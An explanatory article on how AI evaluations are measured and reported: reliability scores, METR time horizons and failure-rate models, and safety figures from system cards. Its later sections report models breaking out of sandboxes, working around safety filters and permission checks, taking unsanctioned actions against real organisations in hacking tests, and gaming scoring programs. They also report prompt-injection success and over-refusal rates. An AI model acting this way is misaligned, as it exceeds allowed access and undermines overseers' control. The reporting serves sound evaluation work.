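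*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses a measure that counts only repeated success. It divides pass^3 by the average success rate, which gives the chance that an agent will succeed at a task twice more after succeeding once. For an agent with the same success rate on every task, this chance is 1% at a 10% success rate and 81% at 90%. The measure would show the improvement that outcome consistency misses, but it depends even more on accuracy, so it would not serve Rabanser and colleagues' purpose of separating consistency from accuracy.

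Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it can't explain the whole result. Robustness makes up a third, and two of its three measures were already close to their maximum of 1 for most models, which left the average little room to rise. The fault test was also quite mild. It made 20% of tool calls fail but allowed up to three retries, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently.

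The reversed Brier score has the opposite problem. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent becomes more "predictable" just by getting more answers right. This score accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the least and most accurate agents. Some of the reliability gain that the researchers found may therefore just reflect higher accuracy.

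How far reliability seems to lag behind accuracy also depends on the scale. Between those two agents, accuracy rises almost fivefold, while overall reliability rises by 23%. If we measure the shortfall from a perfect score instead, the error rate falls by about three quarters (83.3% to 20.0%) and unreliability falls by about half (0.31 to 0.15). Reliability still lags, but by much less. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues note that the straight-line trend would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject that forecast partly because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. If so, plotting unreliability on a logarithmic scale would be a fairer test of whether progress is slow.

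The best evidence for their conclusion is the discrimination scores, which measure how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, where 0.5 means no separation, and no agent scored above 0.75. If an agent fails one task in five and its confidence doesn't indicate which one, the user has to check all five. Prompt robustness also leaves room for improvement, with scores between 0.76 and 0.96. Neither result depends on how outcome consistency is calculated.

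Variation in the order of actions is a less convincing sign of unreliability. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. This makes an agent's work harder to audit, but a programmer who sometimes writes tests before the code and sometimes after it is not unreliable for that reason. The researchers accept that varied approaches can help an agent get around unexpected obstacles, and say users may leave this measure out.

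They also reply to two broader objections. The first is that models will be reliable once they are capable enough, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They agree that this holds for a model that is always right, but argue that leading models are far from that on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Thinkingbox supports their argument, since GPT-5.4 had a higher average there than GPT-6 Astra but was far less consistent.

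The second objection is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight the measures or drop the ones that conflict with their goals. This is sensible for someone choosing an agent, but it weakens the general claim that reliability has barely improved, because the size of the improvement then depends on the weights. However, they chose the measures before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that showed the least progress.

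The essay also considers whether it would still matter how an agent fails if its accuracy were high enough. According to the essay, an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and it expresses doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. The more tasks an agent handles, the harder it is to avoid any failures. An agent that handles 1,000 independent tasks a day would have a 37% chance of completing a day without a failure at a 99.9% success rate, and a 99% chance at 99.999%.

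## Task length at 50%, 80% and 99% success

An agent's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer. METR therefore reports a time horizon, the task length at which an agent's predicted success rate drops to a stated level. An agent with a horizon of two hours at 50% success may have a horizon of only a few seconds at 99%, and the 99% figure depends heavily on which curve the analyst fits.

### How METR measures a time horizon

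METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean is. The current public data cover 228 tasks, which range from about a second to 30 hours. For 29% of them, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate.

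The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent:

success rate on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

In this model the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task doubles in length. Here h is the length at which the success rate is 50%, and β says how steeply success falls around it. METR gives the horizon at any other success rate q as

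horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), and the 99% horizon is h divided by 99^(1/β).

The LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. METR does not publish 99% horizons, but these two figures imply a β of about 0.81, and the formula then gives a 99% horizon of 29 seconds.

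The hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. The figures apply mainly to software work. In METR (2026), a post on the method's limits, one of its developers writes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

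### The latest estimates

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's first paper on the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was about one-fifth as long and grew at a similar pace.

The length of tasks that AI models can finish now appears to be growing much faster. METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold per year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old pace.

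The one-week figure is rough. METR had warned in May that its previous set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new set includes longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates. The uncertainty was already large before. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take 13 months.

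The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is unaffected by an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, but it would change if the error grew with task length. This could happen if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

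METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment and that a program cannot score. Faisal reports that models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can score does not cover this kind of work.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

A chart of time horizons has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests whether the two steps are equally hard. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The paper instead estimates the shape of this relationship from data on 26 AI systems.

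They found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long and is close to a straight line elsewhere. The step from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their two models predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's straight line did, on all 12 measures they used. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

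Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the estimates almost matched METR's original chart. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

The finding matters more for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours. If it flattens, a small gain in ability will let a model complete much longer tasks, which will look like rapid progress. Part of the recent acceleration could come from such flattening, particularly since the set of tasks also changed.

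### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent fails each step with probability ε, and one failed step ruins the task. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of attempts. To find the longest task that an agent can finish with probability q, set (1 − ε)^n equal to q and take logarithms:

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

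The approximation holds because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 60.6% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Because ε is in the denominator, halving the per-step error rate doubles the length of task the agent can finish at any given success rate. Raising per-step success from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles that length, even though the improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps.

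Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so ε should count only the errors they don't repair. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten has an ε of 0.1%, and its horizon is ten times as long as it would be without the repairs. Learning to check its own work could lengthen an agent's horizon as much as a large improvement in basic skill.

### A half-life for AI agents

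The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay published by Forethought. Ord replaced steps with minutes of human working time and supposed that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. With a hazard rate of λ per minute,

success rate on a task of length t = exp(−λt)

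and the horizon at success rate q is −ln(q) / λ. The 50% horizon, ln(2) / λ, is a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of the two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of the four-hour ones.

Dividing one horizon by another removes λ:

horizon at q / horizon at 50% = ln(q) / ln(0.5)

An agent's time horizon at 80% success is 0.32 times its horizon at 50%, and its horizon at 99% is 0.0145 times its horizon at 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have horizons of 39 minutes at 80% and 1.7 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

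If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, these ratios can be converted into delays. The 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon. Ord estimated this delay at about four years, using a doubling time of seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be 22 months.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. It has fitted less well since. The curve predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but the reported 80% horizon was a quarter as long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than a fifth as long for GPT-5.

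### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

Gus Hamilton tested Ord's assumption with a Weibull curve, a standard model of how long things last:

success rate on a task of length t = exp(−(t / s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape of the curve. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises. The ratio of the horizon at success rate q to the 50% horizon becomes (ln(q) / ln(0.5))^(1/κ), so a low κ makes the horizons at high success rates much shorter relative to the 50% horizon.

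Hamilton estimated a κ below 1 for every AI model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put the typical value at about 0.6. A later paper by Ruiqi Zhao gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. The table shows what the curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. The last column uses METR's formula with the slope implied by GPT-5's two horizons.

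| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.9 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39 minutes | 34 minutes | 18 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

A lower κ means a higher success rate on long tasks. On an eight-hour task, this agent would succeed 6% of the time with a constant hazard rate and 20% of the time with a κ of 0.6. People seem to have an even lower κ, about 0.37. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and over 20% of the 12-hour ones. For the 12-hour tasks, a constant hazard rate predicts 6% success and a κ of 0.37 predicts 22%.

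Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve, and the logistic fitted slightly better. According to Ord, the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic estimate, and the data do not show which curve is right. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seems more plausible before the data are considered.

The shapes of the two curves can explain only part of the twentyfold gap between their 99% horizons. If both curves have the same 50% horizon and the same 80% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, their 99% horizons differ only about twofold. The fitted curves must therefore already disagree at 50% or 80%, where there are data to check them. Even if they agreed there, the 99% horizon would still be uncertain, because few tasks are short enough to test a horizon of seconds.

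κ also may not describe what happens during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate within every task. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant hazard rate, the two-hour figure would be 58% squared, or 34%. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind, and this looks like a declining hazard rate.

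*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that fitting the curve more precisely cannot solve this problem. Under Zhao's assumptions, the κ of the fitted Weibull curve is a lower limit for the κ within tasks, so a fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these cases. If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the length at which both runs succeed half the time should be half the ordinary 50% horizon. Requiring r successes in r runs shortens the horizon by a factor of r^(1/κ), where κ now describes how the hazard rate changes within a task. Zhao cites work by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one.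 A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter. The measured ratio corresponds to a κ of about 1.6, which means that the hazard rate rises during the task.

Runs that share a technical fault tend to fail together, which would bias this test towards a rising hazard rate, so Zhao compared runs from different batches. For five leading models in METR's original data, the results were still evidence against a constant or falling average hazard rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the same pattern could appear if human time only loosely tracked a task's difficulty. This is quite plausible, since METR's data contain many tasks that a model always solves or always fails. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected for independent runs under the baseline model.

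If an agent fails mainly on certain kinds of task, a user who needs 99% success may be able to find a kind on which the agent succeeds that often, even when the tasks are long. If the agent is most likely to fail at the start of every task, choosing tasks will help much less.

### Whether 50% is the right level

Critics object that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do unattended, because nobody would leave it alone with work that it fails half the time. Ord writes that much useful work needs 99% success, and METR agrees that at least 98% is needed for tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate, 9 minutes with GPT-5's logistic slope and 2 minutes with a κ of 0.6.

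METR defends the 50% level mainly by arguing that it can be measured. The middle of the curve has many successes and many failures, so a moderate number of tasks is enough to locate it. METR's developer estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the roughly 230 in the whole 2026 suite. It would also require far fewer than 1% of those tasks to be faulty. If 2% were impossible or wrongly scored, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

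Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks, because METR calculates it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. In an example from METR's modelling note, the researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. This happened because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. The note also suggests, with wide uncertainty, that correcting errors in the human times might shorten leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and lengthen their 80% horizons by about 20%.

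METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons do. In the 2025 data, their doubling times were 212 and 213 days. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model's two horizons come from the same curve. If every model's curve had the same slope, β, each horizon would be a fixed multiple of the others, and all of them would double at the same pace. A version with a common β predicted left-out tasks better than METR's usual method. So there is no good evidence that the curves are getting steeper or shallower, which supports METR's expectation for success rates near the middle of the curve.

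The expectation is less reliable near 99%, where rare blunders on easy tasks matter most. METR's note cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Suppose an agent also fails 0.5% of the time on even the shortest tasks. With GPT-5's slope, this would shorten the 50% horizon by about 1% and divide the 99% horizon by 2.3, and the agent would have no 99.9% horizon. Getting better at long tasks would not fix this unless the blunders also became rarer.

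Some evidence from everyday work suggests that benchmark horizons are too optimistic even at 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. By Faisal's account, Naam put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

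That comparison probably exaggerates the gap in ability. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons instead of using horizons that METR had measured for those models. Naam also had to answer the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and with a constant hazard rate its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long as if every task were possible. The lower figure may still be more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate, because the manager's real tasks include impossible ones.

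The 50% horizon remains useful for tracking growth, and for work where someone can check the result and run the agent again. The 99% horizon may become easier to measure as agents improve. METR objects to measuring it partly because the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. They would last between a few seconds and two minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, but between 2 and 35 minutes for one with a 50% horizon of a working week, which is long enough for realistic work. METR would still need hundreds of such tasks with almost no faults.

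## Safe-response rates, violation rates and attack success rates

AI developers usually publish a system card describing their tests and results with each new model. Google DeepMind calls its version a model card. Many safety results in these documents are near 0% or 100%, where the choice between reporting a success rate and an error rate matters most.

Developers report these results in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives a "harmless response rate". This is the share of harmful requests that the model answered without helping to cause the harm. OpenAI has a similar score, "not_unsafe", which is the share of answers without unsafe content. It measures this on a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set. Google DeepMind's 2025 model cards for Gemini gave the change in the violation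 rate since an earlier model, but not the two rates that readers need to judge that change.

### Four results in both forms

In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

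The table lists this result with three others from the second half of 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where users try to get around its rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The last row uses Anthropic's harmless response rates.

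| Test | Older and newer model | Safe share | Failure share | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying inside the sandbox | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 | 61% to 96.9% | 39% to 3.1% | down 92% |
| Refusing to help with hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 59% to 91.5% | 41% to 8.5% | down 79% |
| Resisting 15 injection attempts | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | 94.5% to 98.0% | 5.5% to 2.0% | down 64% |
| Answering harmful requests safely | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 | 97.1% to 94.7% | 2.9% to 5.3% | up 83% |

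The safe share rose by similar percentages in Anthropic's sandbox test (59%) and OpenAI's hacking refusal test (55%), but failures fell about thirteenfold in the sandbox test and only about fivefold in the hacking test. This doesn't mean Anthropic made more progress, because the companies chose different tests and nobody knows how the tests compare in difficulty.

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. That wording is mild for an 83% increase, but the change in harm was probably smaller, because Anthropic grades strictly. Many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included some practical detail. Its policy experts judged the two models comparable in most areas.

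The thirteenfold improvement in the sandbox also depends on the comparison with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 had only 6% fewer violations than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Readers of *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) need to know which model "fewer" refers to as the baseline.

The difference of 0.2 percentage points from Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance. If each model faced 1,000 scenarios, the difference would be 31 violations against 33. It would take about 60,000 independent scenarios per model for a gap this small to be statistically significant. The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would be clear with only 50 scenarios per model.

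### Rankings that depend on the setting

Anthropic tested its models' answers to harmful requests in two settings. One was the bare model, which outside developers reach through a programming interface (API). The other was the consumer website claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions, including some about safety. The table restates the results as failures and also gives the share of sensitive but harmless requests that each model refused.

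| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Wrongful refusals, API | Wrongful refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers more often than any other model, but on claude.ai it nearly matched the best model. The claude.ai system prompt cut its failure rate by a factor of 11, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5. The API figures are more relevant to a company that builds its own product on the model, since its users won't get the claude.ai instructions. Anthropic ran both tests without some of the safeguards it uses in production, so neither column shows the failure rate of the full system.

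Whether the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is larger through the API or on claude.ai depends on the measure. In percentage points, it is larger through the API (1.7, compared with 1.0 on claude.ai). As a ratio, it is larger on claude.ai, where Opus 5 gave three times as many harmful answers as Fable 5.1. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave one and a half times as many as Opus 5.

### Attack success in one attempt or many

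An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attackers' success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The defence therefore succeeded 95.3%, 66.4% and 37% of the time, respectively.

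If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some attack goals are much harder than others. The same effect occurs with pass@k when tasks vary in difficulty.

The ranking of two models can also reverse as the number of attempts increases. Suppose attackers always succeed against model A on one goal in ten and never on the other nine, while every attempt against model B has a 2% chance of success on any goal. With one attempt per goal, the attack success rate is 10% for A and 2% for B. With 100 attempts, the rate is still 10% for A but rises to 87% for B, so A is the safer choice if attackers can keep trying.

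Testing a model in a single setting can miss a serious weakness. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, an attack success rate of zero. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack success rate reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

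The safeguards' effect can be reported as a 27% fall in the attack success rate, from 78.6% to 57.1%, or as a doubling of the share of cases in which the defence held, from 21.4% to 42.9%. The attack rates match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had 14 scenarios, three fewer attacks succeeded with the safeguards, which is too small a difference to establish how well they work.

Companies differ in how much they publish about prompt injection, and Anthropic's figures look the most alarming partly because it published the most. VentureBeat compared documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and gave results for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 in one setting, using known attacks, and Google gave no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

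Readers also need to know which safeguards were on during a test. VentureBeat's headline figure for an Anthropic browser agent was a 31% hijacking rate before safeguards engaged. The Decoder reports a 0% rate for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but says this was in Anthropic's own software. Comparing these rates would mix the effect of a better model with the effect of added safeguards. With only 129 scenarios, the true failure rate behind the 0% result could also be slightly above zero.

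Even a shared benchmark can favour some models. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan built its current injection benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people submitted in public competitions and that worked against several models. Models targeted in those competitions tend to score worse because people tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but the reported attack success rates are probably lower than an attacker would achieve after studying the particular model.

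An attack success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from Fable 5.1 despite its safeguards. They got none from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model. The number of successes is zero if only exploits from Fable 5.1 alone count, and four if exploits made with both models count. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, the four successes would be weak evidence of how much harm Fable 5.1 adds.

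### Wrongful refusals

A violation rate should be reported with the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses or blocks, because a model that refused every request would never break a rule against harmful help but would be useless. Developers often call these errors over-refusals, or false positives when a separate filter does the blocking.

Anthropic tested both errors in Claude Code, its programming agent, with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones about computer security. Each model attempted every request ten times. The published percentages convert to these counts out of 610 runs of each kind:

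| Model | Malicious requests it helped with | Legitimate requests it did not help with |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 59 | 10 |
| Opus 5 | 100 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 57 | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | 57 | 6 |

Of the models in the table, Opus 5 helped malicious users most often and wrongly refused legitimate requests least often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the same pattern in that model, which gave the most help with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused the fewest malicious ones. A report that gave only one of the two rates would make these models look either unsafe or excellent. Mythos 5 wrongly refused fewer requests than Sonnet 5 without helping malicious users more often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects, handling unsafe requests more safely and refusing fewer harmless ones.

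Adding the two columns would be a poor way to rank the models, because malicious requests are much rarer in real use than in a test with equal numbers of each kind. Suppose 100 legitimate security requests arrive for every malicious one. Out of 100 malicious and 10,000 legitimate requests, Opus 5 would help with about 16 malicious ones and wrongly refuse about 33 legitimate ones, while Sonnet 5 would help with 9 and wrongly refuse about 310. Whether preventing seven harmful answers justifies about 280 more refusals depends on what those answers would have led to, since preventing seven attacks on hospitals would justify it but preventing seven pieces of crude malware might not.

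The ranking of two models can also change with the kind of work. Mythos 5.1 was stricter than Opus 5 in Claude Code, but when agents controlled a computer instead of writing code, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of malicious tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Mythos 5.1 therefore helped with these tasks more than twice as often as Opus 5.

Anthropic also puts separate filters around its strongest models. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Pogorelec reports that in early tests, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

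A fall in blocks is good for users only if the filter still catches harmful requests, and readers can tell almost nothing about that from the number of blocks. Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It makes 20,970 blocks, and 95% of them are mistakes. If the filter stopped catching harmful sessions altogether, the total would fall by less than 5%. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, but readers need a separate test of harmful requests to check this.

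Anthropic defines a false positive as a blocked use that it did not intend to block. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks by design, so a blocked request from an honest biologist may not count as one. The false-positive rate measures how well the filter follows Anthropic's policy, but that policy also blocks harmless work.

Making safeguards visible to users can increase false positives. Anthropic at first used safeguards in Fable 5 that users could not see, partly because it could target them narrowly and so make few mistakes. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company apologised for hiding them. It said visible safeguards are easier to get round, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the filters improved.

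### From rates to counts

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, 100 million completions could include almost 10,000 such cases.

An incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million.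 The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because Anthropic added transcripts in which such an incident was very unlikely. Both rates are rough, but one in 47,000 is more relevant to anyone planning another hacking test.

When the denominator is small, the count should come first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking challenge, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access. The violation rate is 21% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%). Reporting that the model stayed within bounds in 79% of runs would also be accurate, but it would draw attention away from the nine incidents.

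An expected count can mislead when failures happen together. Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. If the email has a 2% chance of fooling an agent, the expected number of victims among 1,000 users is 20. But if all the agents run the same model and respond in the same way, the likely outcomes are no victims or a thousand.

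A very small share of a large user base can still be many people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. If the shares have not changed, the figures are now about 1.8 million and 840,000.

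These are counts of people who may be in distress, regardless of how well ChatGPT answered them. If it answered 1% of the 1.8 million badly, that would be 18,000 people a week. OpenAI's estimates also depend on whether it counts users or messages. It found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, a third of the share of users, even though the message figure included implicit signs.

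### Hard tests and ordinary use

On a set of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9% to those 1.8 million people would wrongly imply that the model handles 162,000 of them badly each week. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

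A relative improvement on a test doesn't always carry over to real traffic either. On the difficult suicide conversations, failures fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%, and OpenAI estimated a similar fall of 65% in real traffic. On difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, desired responses rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%, but OpenAI's estimate for real traffic was again a fall of 65%.

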